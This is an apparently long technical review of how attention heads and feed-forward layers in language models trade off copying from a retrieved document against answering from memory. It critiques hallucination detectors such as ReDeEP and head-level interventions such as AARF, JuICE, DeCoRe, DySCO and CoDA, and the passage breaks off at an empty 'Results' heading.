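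$$P_n^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}),\; q(x_n^{\ell})\right)$$

The function $q$ applies the logit lens and then a softmax. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

### What changed in hallucinated responses

Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the parametric score was higher on hallucinated responses. The feed-forward layers most correlated with hallucination were named "Knowledge FFNs".

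Researchers then tested whether the heads most closely tied to hallucination were copying heads. Across heads, the copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap in context scores between truthful and hallucinated responses, and at 0.46 with how well a head's context score predicted truthfulness. Squaring these figures gives 0.17 and 0.21, so a head's copying score accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in either measure. The copying score is also flawed because the published method ranks heads partly by the absolute value of the trace of their token-to-token matrix, so a head that strongly suppresses tokens could rank as high as one that strongly copies them.

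To test for cause and effect, the researchers replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise. As a control, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. They also multiplied the output of the top five Knowledge FFNs by ten, with neighbouring feed-forward layers as the control. Both interventions reduced the probability of the truthful responses significantly more than their controls did.

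The matched controls make this good evidence that these components matter for truthful responses, but it is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in ordinary hallucinations. Random attention destroys all the information a head was picking up, and a tenfold boost is far outside a layer's normal range. The test also measured the probability of the truthful text, which can fall without the model producing an unfaithful answer.

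### Lost after reading

A low context score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the document, or that they attended to the right part and the information was lost afterwards. *ReDeEP* concludes that the second is more common. For responses that Llama-2-7B had hallucinated, the researchers split the document into spans and found the span with the highest average attention while the model was writing the false statement. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span exposed the conflict.

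This agrees with the finding of Basu and colleagues that a head can attend to the answer in a passage while the model answers from memory. It is also compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that copying heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt when a model invented an answer, although the two results seem to conflict. *ReDeEP* ranked spans of the document only against one another, so if a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token and 3% on the right sentence, that sentence can still rank first. The 77.5% figure therefore shows where in the document attention was highest, but not whether it was high enough to affect the answer.

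Even when a head attends strongly to the context, the information could be "lost" in several ways. The head's OV circuit may write little that helps the answer. A suppression head may lower the copied token's logit, as *ReDeEP* suggests, citing McDougall and colleagues. Or the copied signal may reach the output intact and be outweighed. Amplifying the head might help in this last case, but not if the head writes nothing useful. Measuring the direct contribution $\phi$ on the hallucinated responses would help to distinguish these cases.

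### Do the scores measure copying?

The context score doesn't include what a head writes. It uses the head only to select which tokens to average, so two heads that attend to the same tokens get the same score, even if one copies those tokens and the other suppresses them. The score also doesn't depend on how much attention the head gives the document, only on how it ranks the tokens within it.

The head also never receives the formula's vectors as input. These vectors come from the end of the network, after every head and feed-forward layer has contributed. By then, the state at "Okafor" largely encodes a prediction of the word after "Okafor".

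This may explain why nearly all heads show the same difference. Suppose truthful responses are closer in meaning to their documents, so that their final states have an average cosine of 0.6 with the document's, compared with 0.5 for hallucinated responses. A head that picked its tokens at random would then show a gap of about 0.1, even though it had nothing to do with the answer. By the usual threshold, only about 3% to 6% of heads are retrieval heads, so a difference in 98% of heads can't be a mark of copying and fits better with a difference in the responses themselves. Scoring randomly chosen document tokens would show how much of the gap could be due to the heads.

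The parametric score has a similar gap, because it doesn't measure which answer a layer makes more likely. Suppose Lindgren and Okafor each have a probability of 0.5 before a feed-forward layer. The score is about 0.10 whether the layer raises Lindgren or Okafor to 0.9. Feed-forward layers can do the latter, since Basu and colleagues found that the last one in Llama-3-8B had a large effect on answers copied from the passage.

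*ReDeEP* also reports a result that fits poorly with the score's name. It compares hallucinated responses with truthful responses to questions that the model could answer correctly without any document. The Knowledge FFNs scored lower on the truthful responses, even though the model certainly had the relevant knowledge for those questions. Perhaps the prediction had already settled by the later layers, leaving them little to change. If so, a high score would be as much a sign that the prediction was still unsettled in those layers as a sign that the model was using its memory.

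Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found the opposite pattern in a different task. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write reports from up to 15 documents, citing a numbered source after each claim, and examined the models as they produced each citation number. They measured the size of each feed-forward update directly, without the logit lens. In both models, the updates were larger for correct citations than for false ones. Choosing between "1" and "2" differs from choosing between two names, and the size of an update doesn't show which token it favors. Still, the result makes it hard to treat strong feed-forward activity as a fault in itself.

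### How well the detector works

*ReDeEP*'s detector flags a response when its parametric scores are high and its context scores low:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P^{\ell} - \beta \sum_{h \in A} E^{h}$$

Here $F$ is a set of feed-forward layers, $A$ is a set of copying heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. One version scores individual tokens, and another splits the document and the response into chunks. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) on RAGTruth. AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

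| Model | Context score alone, tokens | Parametric score alone, tokens | Both, tokens | Both, chunks | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.723 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.734 | 0.610 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

*ReDeEP* compares its method with about 15 others. Some use a second language model to check the response against the document, and others train a classifier on the model's internal states. The better version of *ReDeEP* beat the best of these other methods by 0.02 to 0.04. On a second dataset, Dolly, the chunk version led by 0.03 to 0.12, but the token version lost to the best other method on two of the three models.

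The detector works, but its success is weak evidence about mechanism. In the token version, adding the parametric score to the context score raised the AUC by less than 0.02. In the chunk version, a head's attention only selects which document chunk to compare with the response. The context score is the similarity between the two, measured with a separate text-embedding model rather than the model's own final-layer states. The best settings also varied widely. On RAGTruth, the token version used one head and ten feed-forward layers for Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers for Llama-3-8B, which gives little support to the idea that memory enters at a few late layers.

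Dassen and colleagues tested the two scores on their citation task and got an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61 for the 8B model, depending on the classifier. Perplexity, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.67, and their own four scores reached 0.74. They object that the context score covers the whole prompt, but the published formula restricts it to the retrieved text. Other papers have kept the framework. *InterpDetect* (2025) reuses both scores, and *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces them with estimates of uncertainty about meaning.

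### Heads that carry remembered answers

The contest account assigns memory to the feed-forward layers, but attention heads can supply remembered answers too. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They measured how much each head's output directly favoured London over Warsaw, which is like $\phi$ but summed over all the positions the head reads. Some heads, which they called in-context heads, consistently favoured the city in the prompt, while others, which they called memory heads, consistently favoured the real capital.

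They then tested Pythia-1.4B on nearly 63,000 pairs of countries and false capitals, multiplying the value vectors of one head at a time by a constant.

| Change to one head | Answers from the prompt | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86% | 4% |
| In-context head turned up | about 38% | about 23% |

Reversing one memory head did far more to make the model answer from context than strengthening one in-context head. Normally, the model was more likely to answer from memory when its training data mentioned the country often. Reversing the memory head removed this tendency, but strengthening the in-context head did not.

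These results match *ReDeEP* in showing that a remembered answer can outweigh a copied one, but they differ on where the remembered answer comes from. Yu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that heads extract stored facts from the subject's position. On the museum prompt, early feed-forward layers could add "Lindgren" to the stream at "Harbour Museum", and a later head could carry it to the last position. The feed-forward layers would still hold the fact, but an attention head would perform the final step, so a sum over heads would mix the remembered and copied names.

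The memory head was also specialized, writing most strongly in directions that corresponded to geographical words. When the researchers applied the same settings to COUNTERFACT, a dataset covering many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more invalid answers.

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, found larger groups of both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used a method that traces an answer's logit backwards through the network and assigns each head a share of the credit, $R_h$, including credit for effects that pass through later layers. They compared answers taken from a false passage with correct answers given without any passage:

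$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ were the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest were the parametric heads. Removing the parametric heads hurt answers from memory, barely affected answers from a passage, and slightly improved accuracy when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. The improvement supports the idea that context and memory compete, though here too attention heads contribute to both.

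Removing the in-context heads damaged answers from a passage, as expected, but also answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain that some of these heads, mostly in the middle layers, process the question, while others, in later layers, retrieve the answer. A model has to process the question whether it answers from the passage or from memory. An unfaithful answer could therefore begin with an error in processing the question, which neither of *ReDeEP*'s scores would detect.

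To test what information parametric heads contribute, Kahardipraja and colleagues saved the heads' outputs from a prompt about one person and inserted them into a question about another. Llama-3.1-8B gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% when the outputs came from random heads. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on how strongly the retrieval heads wrote the answer token. It distinguished answers taken from the passage from answers taken from memory with an AUC of at least 0.94 in all three models. This is a different task from detecting hallucinations, so the figure isn't comparable with *ReDeEP*'s, but the classifier uses what the heads write, which *ReDeEP*'s context score leaves out. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how these heads interact with feed-forward layers.

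### Winning by suppression

A model can also give a remembered answer because other heads suppress the copied one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the model answered from the prompt 96% of the time. Attention contributed more to this result than the feed-forward layers did. In the later layers, the feed-forward contributions also mostly favoured Google, whereas in the contest account they favour the remembered answer.

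L10H7 and L11H10, the two suppression heads described earlier, made up about 70% of everything in the network that favoured Apple over Google. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to that token by five, answers from memory rose from 4% to 50%. This is the best support for *ReDeEP*'s guess about where information goes after a head has read it.

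It is uncertain how far this extends to larger models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found no such concentrated group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. There, boosting the two heads that most favoured memory, or switching off the one that most favoured the prompt, raised the share of answers from memory only from 15% to 22%. They also showed that the suppression heads in GPT-2 don't supply the remembered answer. When they rephrased the prompts as questions and boosted the two suppression heads, the answer from the prompt almost disappeared, but about 1,400 of 4,329 prompts then produced neither that answer nor the remembered one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the possibility that such heads suppress copying in general, which would mean they act against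 true statements in the prompt as well as false ones.

### What tips the balance

Rephrasing the prompt as a question, without changing any head, had already increased how often GPT-2 answered from memory, from 5% to 50%. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports even larger effects in newer models. It repeats the capital-city experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families and adds five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book.

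Larger models relied more on memory, as Yu and colleagues had found, although model families differed widely. This is partly because small models have memorized less. The smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the authors in the test, so when they repeated the false author in the prompt, they had no memorized answer to override. The effect of fame was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-32B. Post-training made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 percentage points on average, but made the Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on it more, by 21 points.

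All 31 models followed the prompt more often when a fluent passage supporting the false statement replaced the single sentence that stated it. Unrelated text had no consistent effect. With a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%, while the rate for one Ministral-3 model fell by 39 points. If the unrelated text simply diluted the copied signal, both rates should have fallen.

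Fouilhé and colleagues found with the logit lens that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. That fits *ReDeEP*'s late feed-forward layers and the late attention layers that He and colleagues found copying names in Qwen3-8B equally well, so the timing alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The wording of the question made the largest difference. Asked in the question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. The researchers used plain text without the chat format that such models normally receive, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. The model's weights and the false statement were the same in both cases, so a model can have heads that are able to copy "Okafor" and still answer "Lindgren" because of how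 the question is phrased.

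## Does strengthening known copying heads make answers more faithful?

If a model answers "Lindgren" even though its copying heads copy "Okafor" from the context, an obvious remedy is to strengthen those heads. Since 2024, researchers have tried several methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Some methods scale up the heads' output, some weaken the heads that oppose them, and others use the heads only to find the evidence.

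### Turning the heads up

The most direct method is AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), which *ReDeEP* proposes alongside its detector. AARF computes the detector's hallucination score for each token. If the score is above a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads $A$ by a factor $s$ greater than 1, and those of the Knowledge FFNs $F$ by a factor $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{a}_h = s\, a_h \;\; (h \in A), \qquad \hat{f}_\ell = r\, f_\ell \;\; (\ell \in F)$$

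The factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. The score depends on final-layer states, so it can be computed only after a full pass, and AARF then needs another pass for each flagged token.

Suppose Lindgren leads Okafor by 0.5. The copying heads add 1 to Okafor's side and other heads add 1.5, while the Knowledge FFNs subtract 2 and other feed-forward layers subtract 1. Multiplying the copying heads' contribution by 5 puts Okafor ahead by 3.5. Shrinking the Knowledge FFNs' contribution to a fifth, without changing the heads, puts Okafor ahead by 1.1. Either change alone is enough to put Okafor ahead, so an improvement from both together doesn't show that copying had been too weak. The sum also leaves out the effect of later layers, which take the scaled outputs as input and may counteract them.

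*ReDeEP* evaluated AARF by having GPT-4o pick the more truthful of two answers, one generated with AARF and one by the unmodified model, for three Llama models on both datasets. It concludes that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". The comparisons are weak evidence even for that modest claim. The prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", so the comparison wasn't blind, and it discouraged ties. AARF was also compared only with the unmodified model, so we don't know whether scaling random heads, or only the feed-forward layers, would have worked as well.

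### Heads that change sides

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) prunes competing heads instead of strengthening copying heads. Its method, PH3, uses patching to sort heads into memory heads and context heads, then prunes the memory heads to get answers from the prompt, or the context heads to get answers from the model's memory.

This assumes that a head always takes the same side. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the assumption on a small Gemma model, using prompts that gave a false capital for a country. Some prompts stated the false capital in one sentence, and others supported it with a fluent paragraph. The researchers zeroed one head at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer in the one-sentence version:

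| Head removed | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, one sentence | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

When the context was one sentence, all four heads worked against the prompt's answer, but when it was a paragraph, heads 9.3 and 13.5 supported it. Pruning all four as memory heads would make the model more faithful to short statements, but would remove two heads that help with longer ones.

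A head can switch between favoring the context's answer and the remembered one because its output depends on what earlier layers have written. Part of the pattern may also come from general disruption, since a damaged model tends to be less sure of whatever it was going to answer, which can look like a change of role. After a supporting paragraph, the remembered capital had a probability of only 0.03, and removing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward part raised it. When the prompt contained no conflict, removing almost any of these parts lowered the remembered capital's probability.

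The effects of intervening on several heads also don't simply add up. Li and colleagues tried to restore the remembered capital after a supporting paragraph. Intervening on the most effective head raised the capital's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24. Intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten helped on its own.

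### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), which works as follows:

1. Scale each head up or down on a handful of examples (four in the main experiments). Keep only heads that never hurt the desired answer in any type of prompt, and take the best few, for example five.
2. Run the model normally and save these heads' outputs.
3. Run it again, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to what the head now writes.

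If $a_h^{(1)}$ is the head's output in the first run and $a_h^{(2)}$ its output in the second, the model uses

$$\tilde{a}_h = a_h^{(2)} + s_h\, a_h^{(1)}$$

where $s_h$ is positive for a head that needs strengthening and negative for one that needs weakening.

Subtracting a head's saved output can favor the remembered answer more than zeroing the head does. Suppose the remembered answer is Lindgren, and two heads normally support Okafor. The second head adds 5 to Okafor's logit, but only because the first head's output directs its attention. Cancelling the first head makes the second stop copying and add 3 to Lindgren's logit instead. Zeroing both heads would remove those 3 points, whereas subtracting the second head's saved output keeps them and lowers Okafor's logit by 5. Li and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer in which a head switches tasks in this way.

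They tested JuICE on six base models from 2023 and 2024. The most relevant results for faithfulness to a document are on NQ-Swap, the set of questions with altered passages that Basu and colleagues also used. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each of three models answered from the passage.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.7 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
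| Instruction in the prompt | 40.9 | 39.6 | 33.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| PH3, heads found with 200 examples | 51.0 | 48.2 | 25.3 |
| PH3, heads found with 4 examples | 50.2 | 25.3 | 22.5 |
| JuICE's approach with a single run | 38.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| JuICE | 58.4 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the model's predictions with and without the document, and boosts the tokens that the document makes more likely. It uses no information about heads. JuICE did best in all three models, and the second run clearly helped. But in each model another method scored within two percentage points of JuICE, and for Llama-3-8B an instruction in the prompt worked almost as well.

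JuICE's lead is larger on the average of five tests, where it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 43.4% to 66.8%. The other four tests come from MemoTrap, which checks whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. On one of these four tests, the model has to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 75.4%. This accounts for more than two-fifths of the average gain.

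JuICE can also steer a model away from its context and toward what it learned in training. To test whether the heads for this carry over to new subjects, Li and colleagues chose them using only capital cities, then applied them to athletes' sports, books' authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters. After a paragraph supporting a false answer, Gemma gave the true one 73.4% of the time on average across all six subjects, up from 0.2%. PH3's heads transferred from capitals to official languages but not to company headquarters. A few heads can therefore have a large effect on which source a model uses, but the same technique can also make a model ignore its document almost completely.

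Inference takes roughly twice as much compute, since every answer needs two runs. The user also has to set the scaling factors on a validation set.

### Contrasting the model with a damaged copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, leave the heads as they are and amplify the difference they make to the prediction. (Gema later led the work on LOCOS.) For each token, they run the intact model and a copy with its top retrieval heads zeroed, chosen by the needle-test score of Wu and colleagues. They then combine the two predictions:

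$$\log p(x) = (1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(x) + c$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If masking the heads makes a token less likely, the formula raises that token's probability. If masking makes no difference, the prediction stays the same. In the main version, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is.

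Two invented cases show the effect, with Okafor and Lindgren as the only possible answers.

| Case | Okafor, intact model | Okafor, masked copy | $\alpha$ | Okafor, after the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is unsure | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 76% |
| Model is confident in Lindgren | 5% | 1% | 0.20 | 7% |

Masking the copying heads makes Okafor several times less likely in both cases, so the heads are contributing to that answer in both. But only the unsure model changes its answer. The entropy rule does little for a model that is confidently unfaithful, which may be when a user most needs the correction. DeCoRe also has a version with a fixed $\alpha$, which avoids this problem but did slightly worse on NQ-Swap.

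The entropy version raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 60.6% to 66.1%, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's from 76.1% to 79.8%. On summaries of BBC articles, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 47.6 to 66.1 for the 8B model and from 61.3 to 65.5 for the 70B model. Accuracy on trivia questions without a document barely changed. The method helps most when there is a document to copy from, which fits the idea that it strengthens copying.

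CAD did better on NQ-Swap, however, reaching 74.2% with the smaller model and 84.7% with the larger one. CAD removes the whole document for its comparison, so it captures everything the document contributes, whichever heads carry it. Unlike CAD, DeCoRe doesn't need anyone to mark which part of the prompt is the document. It also did slightly better than CAD on MuSiQue when the models wrote out their reasoning. With the smaller model, DeCoRe scored 74.5% and CAD scored 73.0%.

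DeCoRe needs a second prediction for every token. A version for the 70B model reduced the computation by using a smaller model as the masked copy, but its accuracy on NQ-Swap was 75.9%, slightly below that of the unmodified 70B model.

### Using copying heads as pointers

In a long text, copying heads may find the right passage but give it too little attention. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3-8B on a task where the model follows a path through a list of links and must find one particular link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads described earlier still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but they gave it far less attention.

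Their method, DySCO, therefore uses these heads to decide what the rest of the model should attend to. Each time the model generates a token, DySCO does three things:

1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads over the text. It also mixes in the averages from previous steps, so that the result doesn't jump around.
2. It selects the tokens with the most attention until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
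3. It runs the whole model and adds $\log \beta$ to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, before the softmax.

The third step multiplies the selected tokens' weights by $\beta$ relative to the others. If $\beta$ is 3 and a selected sentence has 2% of a head's attention, its share rises to about 5.8%.

With texts of 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one conversation among many similar ones. It also raised the model's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, which requires reasoning over realistic documents, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 46% to 52%. The heads came from an existing list made with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the researchers tuned the other settings on MRCR. The gains on the other benchmarks therefore show that the method transfers to new tasks.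 But these benchmarks measure whether the answer is right and don't test cases where the document contradicts the model's memory.

Ye and colleagues also ran DySCO on Qwen3-8B using the same number of random heads to select the tokens. In another version, they used the query-focused heads to select tokens once at the start and kept those tokens for the whole answer.

| Version | Following links, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
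|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads choose | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Tokens chosen once | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

Random heads gave almost none of the gain when the model had to find a specific link at each step, but nearly half of it on the other two tests. Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads also carry a weak signal about which text is relevant. The choice of heads clearly matters, but a sizeable part of the benefit on realistic documents does not depend on it and may come from concentrating attention on fewer tokens.

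DySCO adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token. Reading a long document takes far more computation than writing the answer, so the total rises by only about 4% to 6% when the model generates 8,000 tokens from a 128,000-token input. The percentage increase would be much larger for a short prompt.

### Teaching heads to look for evidence

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, selected a different group of heads. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked heads by how much attention each gave that document while the model was answering, and called the top ones contextual heads. Only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The ranking measures only attention, so a contextual head doesn't necessarily write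 the answer itself.

The researchers first increased these heads' attention to the right document by changing each head's share of attention on it from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85. Doing this in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, higher than the 85% the model achieved when it saw only the right document. A weaker boost ($\tau = 0.3$) in up to 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Reducing the contextual heads' attention to the right document lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the 28% the model scored without that document.

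This is the clearest evidence so far that a small group of heads can limit how well a model uses its context, at least when the context contains many competing documents. But the researchers had to know where the answer was, as in Basu and colleagues' experiment, which forced models to answer from a passage.

Focus directions are meant to remove that requirement. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained one vector to add to its queries and another to add to its keys, so as to maximise attention to the relevant document. The model's own weights stayed fixed. When answering, the head shifts its query at each position $t$ and its key at each position $j$:

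$$q'_t = q_t + \alpha\, d_q, \qquad k'_j = k_j + \alpha\, d_k$$

Here $d_q$ and $d_k$ are the trained vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The head then computes its attention weights from the shifted vectors as usual. Nobody has to mark the relevant document at this stage.

With the top 20 heads and $\alpha = 0.3$, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, about a quarter of the gain from marking the right document. The extra attention came mainly from the first token of the prompt rather than from the wrong documents. Stronger settings also increased attention to the wrong documents, and at $\alpha = 1$ accuracy fell to 45.8%.

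The gains mostly disappeared on new tasks. Zhu and colleagues applied the directions to five models on HELMET, a collection of long-context benchmarks. At 32,000 tokens, adding them to the top 20 heads raised the average score of two models and lowered that of the other three, each by less than one point. On the questions with retrieved documents, which resemble the training task most closely, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score fell from 63.0 to 60.3. Scores on individual tasks sometimes rose a good deal, as when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's went from 48% to 63% on a difficult needle test at 64,000 tokens.

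Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of 48 task categories improved with either a positive or a negative direction. But they tried four settings for each category, two that increased attention to the context and two that decreased it. Even if each setting were as likely to hurt as to help, most categories would have at least one that helped. They suggest that each task may need its own directions.

### Did stronger copying cause the gains?

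Gema and colleagues also measured how masking heads affects Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the contrast step. Their results help show which of DeCoRe's gains come from copying. The figures are accuracy in percent, and those for random heads are averages over several random selections.

| Heads masked | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Top 10 retrieval heads | 42.9 | 66.8 |
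| 10 random heads | 61.4 | 66.8 |
| Top 100 retrieval heads | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| 100 random heads | 54.7 | 74.7 |
| None, with DeCoRe | 66.1 | 74.1 |

The results on NQ-Swap fit the proposed mechanism. Masking ten retrieval heads lowers the score by almost 18 points, while masking ten random heads does not lower it, so contrasting the model with its masked copy should favour the name in the passage.

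On MemoTrap, masking 100 random heads helped about as much as DeCoRe did. Masking random heads is unlikely to make a model copy better, but it could easily disrupt the model's memory of a proverb. A higher MemoTrap score can therefore reflect weaker recall instead of stronger copying. The same doubt applies to the four MemoTrap tests that contribute to JuICE's average, although random damage would need a very large effect to explain a rise from 24.5% to 75.4%.

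In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) raises a related problem with contrastive methods. They favour whatever the weakened copy has lost, which may include ordinary language ability as well as access to the context. For methods that edit a model's internal states, Huang recommends comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. For AARF, this would mean scaling random heads until they change the residual stream as much as the scaled copying heads do. If the random heads produced the same improvement, copying would not explain it.

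A method that passes this test may still work for a different reason than the one proposed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, reversing one memory head increased answers from the prompt far more than strengthening an in-context head did, and PH3 improves faithfulness by removing heads. To show that stronger copying caused the improvement, researchers would need to measure the copied name's direct contribution, $\phi$, before and after the intervention, and check that the answers change where this contribution grows.

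It is also uncertain how much these methods would help current models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Llama-3-8B followed the altered passage on NQ-Swap only 18.5% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's simplest set-up. The two tests differ, but a model that already follows its context so reliably has little to gain on short passages. Long documents leave more room for improvement, and DySCO improved a more recent model on them by raising attention to the evidence in every head, including those that don't normally copy.

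## Can heads that do not normally copy be made to carry evidence?

DySCO raises attention to selected text in every head, including those that don't normally copy, but its purpose is to help a model find things in long documents. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed CoDA specifically to make heads that don't normally copy carry evidence from a retrieved document into the answer. While the model is answering, CoDA rescales the attention of every head in a few layers chosen in advance, without changing the model's weights.

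### Which layers to change

To pick the layers, CoDA uses *ReDeEP*'s context and parametric scores on responses whose tokens carry labels, factual or hallucinated. For token $i$, it adds up both scores from the first layer to layer $l$ and takes the parametric share:

$$CR_i^l = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{l} P_i^k}{\sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(P_i^k + E_i^k\right)}$$

Here $P$ and $E$ are normalised versions of the two scores. For each layer, CoDA then computes the average ratio over all tokens and the gap between the average ratios for hallucinated and factual tokens. It multiplies the two and keeps the layers with the highest products. In the models tested, the gap stayed near zero in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off.

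Because the ratio is cumulative, a layer can have a high score because of differences in earlier layers. Suppose both scores are 0.5 in every layer for every token, except that hallucinated tokens have a parametric score of 0.8 and a context score of 0.2 in layer 2. The gap is 0 after layer 1, 0.15 after layer 2 and 0.10 after layer 3, even though all tokens have the same scores in layer 3. Shi and colleagues don't report what happens when CoDA edits other layers, so it is unclear how much the choice of layer matters.

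### How CoDA rescales attention

In each chosen layer, CoDA does the following:

1. It averages the attention weights over all heads and computes how much attention each token receives, on average, from every position in the text. The $K$ context tokens that receive the most become anchors.
2. In each head, it compares every token's value vector with those of the anchors, using the cosine, and averages the results.
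3. It stretches these averages so that the lowest in the head becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. It turns each stretched similarity $\tilde S_j^h$ into a weight and multiplies the head's attention to token $j$ by it.

The weight is

$$w_j^h = \alpha + (2-2\alpha)\,\sigma\!\left(\tau\,(\tilde S_j^h - 0.5)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The constant $\alpha$ sets the minimum weight and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around the midpoint. The paper gives no values for $\alpha$, $\tau$, $K$ or the number of layers. With a minimum of 0.5 and a sharpness of 10, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of about 1.48, 0.5 gives exactly 1, and 0.1 gives about 0.52.

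Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on "Okafor", with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.8 on other tokens, all with a similarity of 0.1. Rescaling changes these weights to about 0.30 and 0.41. Okafor's share rises from 20% to about 42%, but the total falls from 1 to about 0.71 because the published formula doesn't make the weights add up to one again. "Okafor" now contributes about 1.5 times as much to the head's output as before, and the other tokens contribute about half as much.

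### Results

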